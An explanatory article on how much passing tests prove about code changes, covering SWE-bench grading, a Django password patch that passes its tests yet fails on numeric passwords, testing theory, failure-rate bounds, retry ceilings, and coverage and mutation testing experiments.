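# How well passing tests certify that a code change is correct

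## What a test suite checks when code changes

A software test is a short program that runs another program on a chosen input and checks the result. Developers collect tests into a test suite, and many teams accept a change to their code only if every test in the suite passes. Companies that build AI coding agents (language models that read and edit a project's files and run commands) also use test results to score and train the agents. How strongly a pass indicates that a change is correct depends on which inputs the tests use and how they check the output.

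### Tests, oracles and regressions

Suppose a calendar program contains a function that returns the number of days in February for a given year. A test for it can be one line long:

```python
assert days_in_february(2023) == 28
```

The computer calls the function with 2023 and compares the result with 28. If they match, the test passes; if not, the line raises an error and the test fails. The number 28 is the test oracle, the general term for whatever is used to judge whether an output is right. Here the oracle is a value that a person typed in, but it can also be a formal specification or an older version of the program whose output the new version has to match.

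A function that returns 28 for every year passes this test too. A second test, which expects 29 for 2024, catches that mistake. But a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes both tests and gives the wrong answer for 2100. Adding more tests doesn't remove the problem entirely. Under the standard definition in SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, part of a guide to software engineering from the IEEE Computer Society, testing means checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain.

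The February test is a unit test, which exercises one function or module on its own. An integration test runs several parts together, such as the calendar and the database that stores its appointments. Unit tests are fast and give the same result every time, partly because their authors replace slow or unreliable components with stand-ins that return prepared answers. Graves, in *Larger Testing*, a chapter on testing practice at Google, notes that the engineer who writes a unit test usually also writes its stand-ins, often for a component that somebody else built, and can be mistaken about how the real component behaves. In that case the test passes but the assembled system fails. Graves also notes that unit tests cover only the behaviours and inputs their author anticipated, while most problems that users find are ones nobody anticipated. Integration tests catch some of the problems that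 unit tests miss, but they are slower and fail more often for reasons unrelated to the code, and the number of scenarios to try grows very quickly as a system gains parts.

A change that repairs one function can break another. Developers call the loss of behaviour that used to work a regression, and rerunning existing tests can reveal it. SWEBOK defines regression testing as the selective retesting of software to verify that a modification has had no unintended effects. It is selective because rerunning everything on a large system takes time and effort. Developers who fix a bug often add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, then keep it in the suite to detect the bug if it returns.

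### What a certificate would require

A certificate of correctness is evidence that anyone can check and that cannot exist for incorrect work. For example, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime. Anyone can multiply them on paper in a minute, and no prime number is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1.

A passing test suite meets the first requirement well, since any computer with the right software installed can rerun the tests. It doesn't meet the second, because the February function that goes wrong in 2100 passes just as a correct one does. When a patch (a proposed change to a program's source code) is wrong but passes the tests, the result is a false positive.

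Tests can also reject a correct patch, which is called a false negative. For example, a test may check for a particular function name that the author of the patch had no way of knowing. False negatives are a more serious problem when tests are used for scoring than for certification, because a score counts the task as unsolved, while a missing certificate only leaves the patch unproven.

### How SWE-bench turns a merged pull request into a task

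Most open-source projects on GitHub keep a public record of their repairs. Someone files an issue (a bug report or request), and someone submits a pull request (a patch with a description), which the project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark for language models. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

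Each surviving pull request supplies the parts of a task:

- The issue text, meaning the title and description of the issue, becomes the assignment.
- The code before the fix is the whole project as it stood when the pull request began, typically several hundred thousand lines.
- The reference fix is the part of the pull request that changes the program itself.
- The test patch is the part that changes test files, which a script recognises by words such as "test" in the file path.

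Jimenez and colleagues added the test patch to the old code and ran the affected test files twice, first without the reference fix and then with it. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the issue is resolved. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that existing behavior still works. They discarded every pull request that had no fail-to-pass test. They also discarded those where the first run stopped on a missing name, because such a test may call a function that the reference fix introduces, and nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so whether a patch is judged to resolve the issue often depends on a single test.

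The model receives the issue text and the old code and returns a patch without seeing the tests. The grading program then restores the old code, adds the test patch and the model's patch, and runs the same test files. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A patch that fully repairs the fault but breaks one old behaviour scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the grading program runs only the files that the test patch touches. This leaves out most of the project's suite, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that a test in another file would have caught.

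Two later collections use the same design. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for clear issue texts and fair tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder tasks, 731 of them public, that require longer fixes. Where needed, its task descriptions include the class and function names that the tests use, so that a valid solution does not fail because it chose different names.

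In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that when an edit passes the fail-to-pass tests, "this means the edit solves the issue." One of the tasks from Django, a widely used framework for building websites in Python, shows how an edit can pass these tests without solving the issue.

### A wrong patch that passes: django-10973

Django has a command that opens a terminal session with a site's database. For PostgreSQL, the command starts a program named psql and gives it the user name, host and password from the site's settings. Older versions of Django wrote the password to a temporary file for psql to read. Bowring, in *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, proposed the simpler method of putting the password into PGPASSWORD, an environment variable (a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts), and launching psql with the Python function `subprocess.run`,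 which can set such variables for a single program. The three-sentence description does not mention the password's data type.

The core of the patch that the maintainers merged, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, is two lines long:

```python
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The patch adds the password to a copy of the current environment variables and passes that copy to `subprocess.run`. The call `str(passwd)` converts the password to a string, Python's type for text, and has no effect if the password is already a string. The conversion is necessary if someone has entered a number in the settings, because `subprocess.run` doesn't accept numbers as values of environment variables.

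Reduced to the part that concerns the password, the main test in the merged pull request amounts to this:

```python
settings = {'database': 'dbname', 'password': 'somepassword'}
command, password_sent = self._run_it(settings)
assert password_sent == 'somepassword'
```

The helper `_run_it` replaces `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that records the command and the value of PGPASSWORD without starting psql. The full test compares both with the expected values. It fails on the old code, which does not call `subprocess.run`, and passes on the reference fix. The neighbouring tests in Django's file cover a password with a colon, a password with an accented letter and no password, but none uses a number as the password.

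Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, who tested accepted patches from leading agents a second time, found 25 patches for this task that leave the conversion out. One came from the agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, at that time the top entry on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard:

```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

All 25 passed the original tests. Setting the password to the number 12345 separates them from the reference fix:

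| Password in the settings | Reference fix | Patch without `str()` |
|---|---|---|
| `'somepassword'` | psql starts with the password `'somepassword'` | psql starts with the password `'somepassword'` |
| `12345` | psql starts with the password `'12345'` | Python raises a type error and psql never starts |

When Yu and colleagues added a test with non-string passwords, the 25 patches failed it. The stand-in had made the fault harder to detect because it accepts a value of any type. Even a test that used 12345 would have to compare the recorded value with the string `'12345'` to detect the fault. Graves warns about this mismatch between a stand-in and the real component.

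The 25 patches are wrong by the standard of the reference fix and the requirements of `subprocess.run`, but much less clearly wrong by the standard of the issue text. They do what Bowring asked for and break nothing that used to work. A numeric password also crashed the old version, because the code that Django removed called a text-editing method on the password. Counting false positives always requires a second oracle, stronger than the tests being examined, and any doubts about that oracle also apply to the count.

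### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI used the opposite case, the task scikit-learn-14520 from the library scikit-learn, to explain why SWE-bench needed screening. In the issue behind the task, a user reports that a function accepts an option named `copy` but ignores it. A developer could reasonably make the option work, but the maintainers decided to phase it out. Their test passes only if the program issues a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will disappear) with the exact wording, including version numbers, that they chose in the pull request discussion. The model does not see that discussion, and a patch that makes `copy` work fails the test.

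The task astropy-13033, from a library for astronomers, has a similar test. The issue is about a confusing error message, and the test passes only with the maintainers' replacement text, so an equally clear message with different wording fails. When Yu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests for this task, one of them had the same fault, and a later step loosened it to check for a few key words and the relevant column names. A test that compares the whole message word for word will catch more bad messages than one that checks for key words, but it will also reject more good ones.

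### Scores and rewards

People use the verdict in two ways, the first of which is grading. A benchmark score is the share of tasks on which an agent's patch passes, so false positives raise the score and false negatives lower it. These errors can cancel out in the total, so they may matter little for a leaderboard, but the individual verdicts are still wrong, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to merge a particular patch.

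The second use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a reward (usually 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail), and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned the reward. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SWE-bench-style tasks can be used for this training as well as for evaluation. Besides distorting a count, a false positive then causes training to reinforce a wrong patch exactly as it would a right one.

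Whether this matters in practice depends on how often incorrect changes pass, what a model learns from rewards that are sometimes mistaken, and how much ordinary programming work comes with tests good enough to serve as rewards. SWE-bench drew on a dozen popular, well-maintained projects, which may have better tests than most. These three factors have to be measured, whereas what a finite number of passed tests can prove is a question of logic.

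## What passing tests can prove in theory

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. Their theorem is compatible with Dijkstra's claim because it applies only to tests with properties that nobody can establish in general. Later researchers either restricted the range of programs until a finite number of tests could prove something, or gave up on proof and asked how often a program that passes its tests will still fail.

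### When a finite set of tests is a proof

A test criterion is a rule that decides which sets of tests count as thorough, such as "run every line of the program at least once". As Zhu, Hall and May (1997) explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of the field, Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem requires a criterion with two properties:

- **Reliability:** all test sets that meet the criterion give the same verdict, so a program that passes one of them passes them all.
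- **Validity:** if the program has an error, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program has an error but passes a test set that meets a reliable and valid criterion. Because the criterion is valid, the program fails some other test set that meets it. But the criterion is also reliable, so a program that passes one such set passes them all. Both can't be true, so the program has no error.

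The February function that treats every fourth year as a leap year shows how hard it is for a criterion to be both valid and reliable. The criterion "any three years" is valid for this function because 2100 could be one of the three, but it is unreliable because most choices leave 2100 out. The criterion "exactly the years 2023 and 2024" is reliable because only one test set meets it, but it is not valid. Those two tests run both paths through the function, one for years divisible by four and one for the rest, but do not reveal the error. Goodenough and Gerhart likewise used examples to show that running every statement or path is usually not enough.

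Zhu and colleagues credit Weyuker and Ostrand with observing that, for any given program, every criterion is valid, reliable or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error but every qualifying test set passes, which makes the criterion reliable. For a correct program, every criterion is both valid and reliable because no test fails. To rely on the theorem, a tester therefore needs to know a good deal about the program's errors already.

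Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, proposed a more usable idea, the revealing subdomain. This is a group of inputs on which the program is either always right or always wrong, so one test shows which. The calendar rule suggests four groups: years not divisible by 4, years divisible by 4 but not by 100, years divisible by 100 but not by 400, and years divisible by 400. Passing tests for 2023, 2024, 2100 and 2000 then prove the function correct, provided it treats all the years in each group alike. That is an assumption about the programmer, and a function with a special case for 2031 would violate it.

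### Why no procedure finds such tests for every program

Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no procedure can produce, for every program, a set of tests that exposes an error whenever the program is wrong. Such a set always exists, because one input on which the program fails is enough if it is wrong, and any set will do if it is correct.

The halting problem shows that no procedure can supply, for every program, a finite set of tests that exposes any error. Given any program Q, one can build a program P that accepts a number n, runs Q for n steps, and returns 1 if Q has finished by then and 0 otherwise. If P is supposed to return 0 for every n, it is correct only if Q never finishes. If a procedure could supply a finite set of tests that exposes any error in P, a computer could run those tests and find out whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing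 proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q.

This result assumes nothing about how people write programs, but it does assume that inputs can be of unlimited size. Tests can cover every year in a calendar program that accepts only the years 1 to 9999. But exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

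Restricting the kind of program helps more. Two different polynomials of degree at most n agree on at most n inputs, so n + 1 tests are enough to identify which one a program computes. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow developed a method for programs whose control structure moves between a limited number of states, as a login dialogue does. The tester has to assume an upper limit on the number of states. Both guarantees are theorems, but somebody has to know from evidence other than the tests that the program belongs to the restricted class.

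### Proof relative to a list of alternatives

Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) build on Budd and Angluin's distinction between two notions of correctness in testing. Under the first, the tests have to show that the program is equivalent to a specification. Under the second, they only have to distinguish it from a chosen set of alternative programs. A test set is adequate in this relative sense if every alternative that behaves differently from the program gives a different output on at least one test.

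If the program passes an adequate test set and the alternatives include a correct program, then the program is correct. Both programs give the expected output on every test. If they behaved differently on any input, at least one test would have given different outputs for them.

Suppose that a programmer asked for the February function can only have used one of four rules:

| Rule for leap years | 2023 | 2024 | 2100 | 2000 |
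|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Every fourth year | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Every fourth year except all century years | 28 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| The actual calendar rule | 28 | 29 | 28 | 29 |

The tests for 2100 and 2000 are enough to prove that a function uses the actual rule, because no other row has 28 followed by 29 in those columns. The test for 2023 doesn't help, because every row has the same value in that column. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that a finite set of tests always suffices when the program being tested and the correct program both belong to a known finite list. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the length doubles the bound.

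The weak point is the assumption that the list contains a correct program. Mutation testing, in which the alternatives are copies of a program with small deliberate faults, relies on a similar assumption that competent programmers write nearly correct code. The list must also contain the mistakes that people or models really make, such as the missing call to `str()` in django-10973.

### Weyuker's axioms

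In 1986, Elaine Weyuker published axioms that any sensible test adequacy criterion should satisfy. As Zhu and colleagues describe them, every program must have some adequate test set, the criterion must not always require testing every possible input, and an empty test set is never adequate. An adequate set must also remain adequate when tests are added, a property called monotonicity.

Under other axioms, two programs can compute the same function, or have nearly the same text, and still need different tests. For example, one February function might apply the calendar rule in a short formula while another looks up the answer in a table with 400 entries. Four well-chosen years test the formula reasonably well but leave 396 entries of the table unchecked. Similarly, tests that are adequate for the reference fix in SWE-bench can be inadequate for a patch that works quite differently. Weyuker's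 axioms also allow for every part of a program to be adequately tested while the whole is not.

The axioms helped researchers find defects in existing criteria. The original definition of mutation adequacy required the program to pass all its tests, so adding a test that it failed could make an adequate set inadequate, which violates monotonicity. Some criteria based on the flow of data through a program had no adequate test set for certain programs and had to be redefined. But most criteria satisfy the axioms, so critics including Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, questioned how useful the axioms are for comparing criteria. Meeting a criterion also doesn't guarantee correctness, since Zhu and colleagues note that, under every criterion in their survey, a program can pass an adequate test set and then fail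 on another input.

### Programs whose output nobody can check

The discussion so far assumes that the correct output for each test is known. Weyuker (1982) drew attention to programs whose correct output nobody knows, such as a simulation written to find an unknown result. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) point out that when a program is tested against a formal specification, the ideal test set, which contains every case, is usually infinite, and for some cases a tester cannot decide whether the program returned a correct result.

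Testers can still compare the outputs of two independently written programs, or check a property that any right answer must have, such as a sorted list containing the same items as the original. Either check can expose a fault, but two programs can share a mistake, and a wrong answer can have the right property. A pass therefore shows only that the outputs agree or that the property holds.

### What random tests show about failure rates

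A more modest goal than proving correctness is to show that a program rarely fails. Let p be the program's failure rate, meaning the probability that it gives a wrong result on an input from real use. A tester draws N such inputs independently, and the program passes on all of them. A program with failure rate p does this with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). To find the failure rates that make such a run of passes unlikely, choose a small probability d and set e^(−pN) equal to it. The solution is:

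```text
p = ln(1/d) / N
```

With 300 tests and d = 5%, the result is 3.0/300, or about 1%. A program that fails on more than 1% of real inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The probability that the failure rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common bad programs were before the test. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about three million passes, and no number of passes lowers it to zero.

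Suppose users of the calendar program ask about the 400 years from 2001 to 2400 equally often. The function that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong for 2100, 2200 and 2300, so it fails 0.75% of the time. It has about a one in ten chance of passing 300 randomly drawn tests.

The derivation makes four assumptions, and tests written by hand usually break all of them:

- The tests follow the same distribution as future use. Developers instead choose inputs that seem typical or tricky to them.
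- The tests are independent. Developers often copy a test and change one value, so ten tests may check almost the same thing.
- The oracle is right every time. In Django's password test, the stand-in accepted values that the real function rejects.
- Nobody adjusted the program to fit the tests. Developers normally edit their code until the tests pass.

The formula therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary test suite, because its tests aren't drawn at random. Even if the single fail-to-pass test in a typical SWE-bench task were a random draw, one pass would rule out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. A well-chosen test can be much better at catching a fault than a random one. A test for the year 2100 catches the leap-year fault every time, while 300 random tests miss it about 10% of the time. Hand-written tests may be very good at finding faults, but we can't calculate a failure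 rate from their passes.

Some methods combine deliberate choice with random sampling. Zhu and colleagues describe work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which the tester divides the inputs into groups, each with its own share of real use and cost of failure. If no test fails, the best allocation gives each group tests in proportion to its share multiplied by its cost. For example, a group that makes up 1% of use but whose failures cost 50 times as much as failures in the other groups should get about a third of the tests.

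### Choosing one candidate out of many

The bound above applies to one program chosen without looking at its test results. An agent may instead write M candidate patches and keep one because it passed. Even if every candidate is bad, one of them may pass by chance.

A candidate with failure rate p passes all N random tests with probability at most e^(−pN). The probability that at least one of M such candidates passes is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, M × e^(−pN). This step, called the union bound, holds even if the candidates resemble each other. Setting the sum equal to d gives:

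```text
p = ln(M/d) / N
```

With 300 tests and 95% confidence, the bound rises from about 1% for one candidate to 3.3% for 1,000 candidates. It takes about 990 tests to bring it back to 1%. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, M, because M appears inside a logarithm.

The formula with M = 1,000 holds only if the candidates do not depend on the test results. If an agent sees the results and revises its patch, M has to count every patch it might have written. If the patch could be any text of 100 eight-bit characters, M is 2^800. In that case, 300 passes give a bound above 100%, which is uninformative, and a bound of 1% requires about 56,000 tests. This is a worst-case calculation, and an agent that tries to solve the problem may do much better, but the assurance then comes from what is known about the agent as well as from the tests.

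### How likely a passing patch is to be correct

The chance that a passing patch is correct depends on three numbers: the base rate r, the share of all submitted patches that are correct; the false positive rate FP, the share of wrong patches that pass; and the false negative rate FN, the share of correct patches that fail.

Take 1,000 patches, half of them correct, with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 5%. Of the 500 correct patches, 475 pass. Of the 500 wrong ones, 100 pass. So 475 of the 575 passing patches are correct, or about 83%. In general:

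```text
chance that a pass is correct = r(1 − FN) / (r(1 − FN) + (1 − r)FP)
```

This is Bayes' rule, and it is exact for any pool of patches that has these rates. The result depends heavily on the base rate. With the same tests, a passing patch is correct 98% of the time if nine patches in ten are correct, but only 35% of the time if one in ten is. False positives usually matter more than false negatives. In the example with half the patches correct, eliminating false negatives raises the share of passing patches that are correct by less than one percentage point, while halving the false positive rate raises it to 90%.

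The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of passing patches that are wrong, and papers use the same name for both. In the example, the false positive rate is 20%, and 17% of passing patches are wrong. If only one patch in ten were correct, the false positive rate would still be 20%, but 65% of passing patches would be wrong.

### Retrying until the tests pass

If a program can check patches automatically, an agent can keep trying until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives limit the accuracy of this method. More attempts make it more likely that some patch passes, but they don't help distinguish correct passing patches from wrong ones. The method's accuracy therefore can't exceed the probability that a passing patch is correct, which is given by the formula above.

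Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact expression for a limited number of attempts. Let a be the chance that one attempt is correct and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. If the attempts on a task are independent, the chance of ending up with a correct patch after at most N attempts is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). With the error rates from the example, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Half of attempts correct | One attempt in ten correct |
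|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 33.2% |
| Unlimited | 82.6% | 34.5% |

A model that is right on 40% of single attempts therefore beats the weaker model in the last column, however many attempts the weaker one gets. Stroebl and colleagues found real cases of this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They generated many solutions with models of different strengths, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on the accepted solutions. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. A ceiling provably exists for any checker with a fixed, nonzero false positive rate, but its height has to be measured. In this experiment, a subset of exercises with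 poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

When tasks differ in difficulty, a solution that passes on a later attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes on an earlier attempt. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama writes correct solutions 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a solution that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. That falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. Nearly all the easy tasks have passed before the third attempt, so a task that reaches it is almost certainly hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly reports that the more attempts a model needs on a mathematical problem before its first accepted answer, the more likely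 that answer is to be wrong.

Retrying can therefore do harm if a wrong patch is worse than no patch. In the same model, an attempt at a hard task produces a correct solution 13% of the time and a false positive 22% of the time, so another try loses value on average once the harm from a false positive exceeds about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct solution. In the HumanEval experiment, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm from a false positive was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computing.

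A later paper, *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), examines this ceiling for checkers that return a score, such as a language model's rating of an answer. With these checkers, the user can demand a higher score and keep sampling. If some threshold rejects every wrong answer and still accepts some correct ones, accuracy can reach 100%. Otherwise it usually levels off at a value that depends on how well the checker separates right from wrong answers near the top of its scale. Dorner and colleagues also proved that results from a few attempts generally cannot predict this limit, because the same early gains can be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfect accuracy. A fixed pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to raise, so its users have to add or improve tests to raise the ceiling.

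Iyengar measured the false positive rate of HumanEval's original tests, meaning the share of wrong solutions that pass. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, perhaps because the strong model's mistakes are subtler and so harder for the tests to catch. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models have more wrong solutions among their passes, because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct solution. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passes are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The false positive rate depends on who wrote the code as well as on the tests, so a rate measured on one model's patches may not hold for another's.

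## Experiments on coverage and mutation testing

Researchers cannot count the faults that a test suite will miss, so they use substitutes such as the share of the program that the tests execute or the share of planted faults that the tests detect. Several groups have examined how well these two measures predict the detection of real faults. Their results at first seemed contradictory, mostly because the groups disagreed about how to treat test suite size.

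### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Its common forms differ in what they count:

- Statement coverage counts the executable statements that run.
- Decision coverage, also called branch coverage, counts the outcomes of each decision. An `if` needs one test in which its condition is true and one in which it is false.
- Modified condition coverage counts combinations. A decision that joins n simple conditions with "and" or "or" needs 2^n tests, so three conditions need eight.

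Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* that the US aviation standard DO-178B requires a criterion closely related to modified condition coverage for the most critical aircraft software.

A test cannot expose a mistake in a line that it never runs, so low coverage is a good reason to distrust a pass. High coverage is a weaker reason to trust one, because a test can run a faulty line without checking its effect. In django-10973, the original tests ran the line in the faulty patch that sets the password and still passed.

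### Mutation testing step by step

Mutation testing measures whether the tests react when the code changes. It has four steps:

1. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. The rules for making these changes are mutation operators. Common operators replace a constant, swap one arithmetic or comparison sign for another, alter a branch condition or delete a statement.
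2. The tool runs the test suite on every mutant.
3. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives.
4. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that a test could kill.

Suppose a library lends books with three free days after the due date and then charges 2 euros a day:

```python
def late_fee(days):
    fee = 0
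    if days > 3:
        fee = 2 * (days - 3)
    return fee
```

Suite A checks that one day costs 0 euros and five days cost 4. Suite B checks that one day costs 0 euros and four days cost 2. Both suites run every line and both outcomes of the `if`, so each has 100% statement coverage and 100% decision coverage. Five mutants separate them:

| Change | Fee for 1 day (correct: 0) | Fee for 5 days (correct: 4) | Fee for 4 days (correct: 2) | Suite A | Suite B |
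|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `days > 3` becomes `days < 3` | −4 | 0 | 0 | killed | killed |
| Fee calculation deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | killed | killed |
| `days > 3` becomes `days > 4` | 0 | 4 | 0 | survives | killed |
| `2 * (days - 3)` becomes `2 + (days - 3)` | 0 | 4 | 3 | survives | killed |
| `days > 3` becomes `days >= 3` | 0 | 4 | 2 | survives | survives |

Suite A misses the change from multiplication to addition because 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 are both 4. The mutant in the last row takes a different path only when a book is three days late, and then it calculates 2 × 0, which is the correct fee. It is an equivalent mutant: it behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. Excluding it, suite A has a mutation score of 50% and suite B has 100%.

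No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person has to inspect the mutants that survive the tests. That is impractical with tens of thousands of mutants, so researchers often assume that any mutant that survives the developers' full suite is equivalent. This assumption overstates the number of equivalent mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes classified up to 35% of a program's mutants as equivalent on this basis.

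A test suite can get a perfect mutation score and still miss a rule that the programmer left out, because mutation operators only alter existing code. If the library also caps fees at 20 euros and the programmer forgot the cap, suite B gets a perfect score even though it never tests a long delay.

### The two assumptions

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests which catch simple errors also catch much more complex ones. Without the coupling effect, a tool would have to try combinations of changes as well as single ones, and 1,000 single changes make about 500,000 pairs.

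In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980), Budd, DeMillo and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for some restricted kinds of program. One kind is the decision table, a list of rules that prescribe actions for combinations of conditions. The proof applies to tables whose rules cover every case without overlapping, and in which no two rules prescribe the same actions. Tests that kill every mutant of such a table with one altered entry, and use each rule at least once, distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. With 20 conditions and 10 rules, there are over a million possible inputs but at most 400 mutants, so 400 tests are enough. Budd and colleagues also showed that the proof needs some such restriction, by constructing two different tables in which rules share actions, and a set of tests that kills all the mutants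 of one table but cannot distinguish it from the other.

For ordinary programs, the support is empirical. In *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce examined bug fixes from a large random sample of projects in four programming languages. A typical fault involved only three or four tokens (names, numbers or symbols), which fits the competent programmer hypothesis, but it seldom matched a change that a traditional mutation operator would make. Ahmed (2021) also concluded that the hypothesis seems true but that the usual operators cannot produce some important kinds of real bug. Mutation testing can still work if tests that kill mutants also catch these other bugs. Earlier experiments had shown that tests for simple mutants catch complex mutants, but not whether they catch real faults.

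### Real faults and the mutants that resemble them

Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seem harder to detect. But the real faults in that study all came from one C program of about 6,000 lines. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 real faults from five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines, and generated 230,000 mutants.

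They searched the projects' histories for bug fixes that came with a test failing on the old code and passing on the new code, and removed unrelated changes from each fix. For each such test, they built two suites that differed only in that test. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the suite that catches the real fault should also kill more mutants.

The mutation score rose in 362 of the 480 pairs (75%), while statement coverage rose in only 46%. Some of the extra kills came from running new code. Tests that raised coverage killed 28 additional mutants on average, compared with two for tests that left coverage unchanged, 40% of which killed none.

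For 73% of the faults, at least one test that caught the fault also killed an additional mutant. Just and colleagues call these faults coupled to mutants. They inspected the other 95 faults by hand:

- **Stronger operators (25 faults).** An existing operator would have to do more, for example by also deleting `return` statements.
- **New operators (7 faults).** In four of these, the programmer had forgotten to pass a value through a function, such as one that makes text safe to display on a web page.
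- **No suitable operator (63 faults).** In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Others involved superfluous code, calls to a similar but wrong function, or numerical errors.

One of the numerical errors was the condition `u * v == 0`, which the developers replaced with `(u == 0) || (v == 0)`. The original condition can be true when neither variable is 0, because 65,536 × 65,536 overflows to 0 with 32-bit integers.

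The missing `str()` in django-10973 resembles the forgotten function calls. Just and colleagues suggest a mutation operator that replaces such a call with its argument. Applied to Django's reference fix, it would turn `str(passwd)` into `passwd`. This mutant would survive the original tests, showing that they don't detect the missing call.

The 73% figure is rough. It includes faults whose tests killed extra mutants only because those tests reached new code, and it excludes faults if other tests had already killed the mutants closest to them.

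In a second experiment, Just and colleagues automatically generated 35,141 test suites. For 194 faults, some of these suites detected the fault and others did not. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was usually moderate or strong, and it was significantly higher than the correlation for statement coverage in four of the five programs. When they compared suites that detected a fault with suites that did not, using only mutants in code that both ran, the detecting suites still had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults.

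### What happens when suite size is held fixed

A suite with more tests usually executes more code, kills more mutants and detects more faults. A high coverage or mutation score might therefore predict fault detection only because it indicates a large suite.

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether test suites with higher coverage are also more effective, using five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, and so on up to 3,000 where the program had enough), 31,000 suites in all. They measured effectiveness by the share of mutants killed, so the experiment contains no real faults. They compared the rankings by coverage and by effectiveness using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

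τ for statement coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95 when suites of all sizes were analyzed together. It was always lower among suites of equal size, but the drop varied widely. It fell to essentially zero for the date library Joda Time, but ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 for Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents. The stricter forms of coverage gave nearly the same results.

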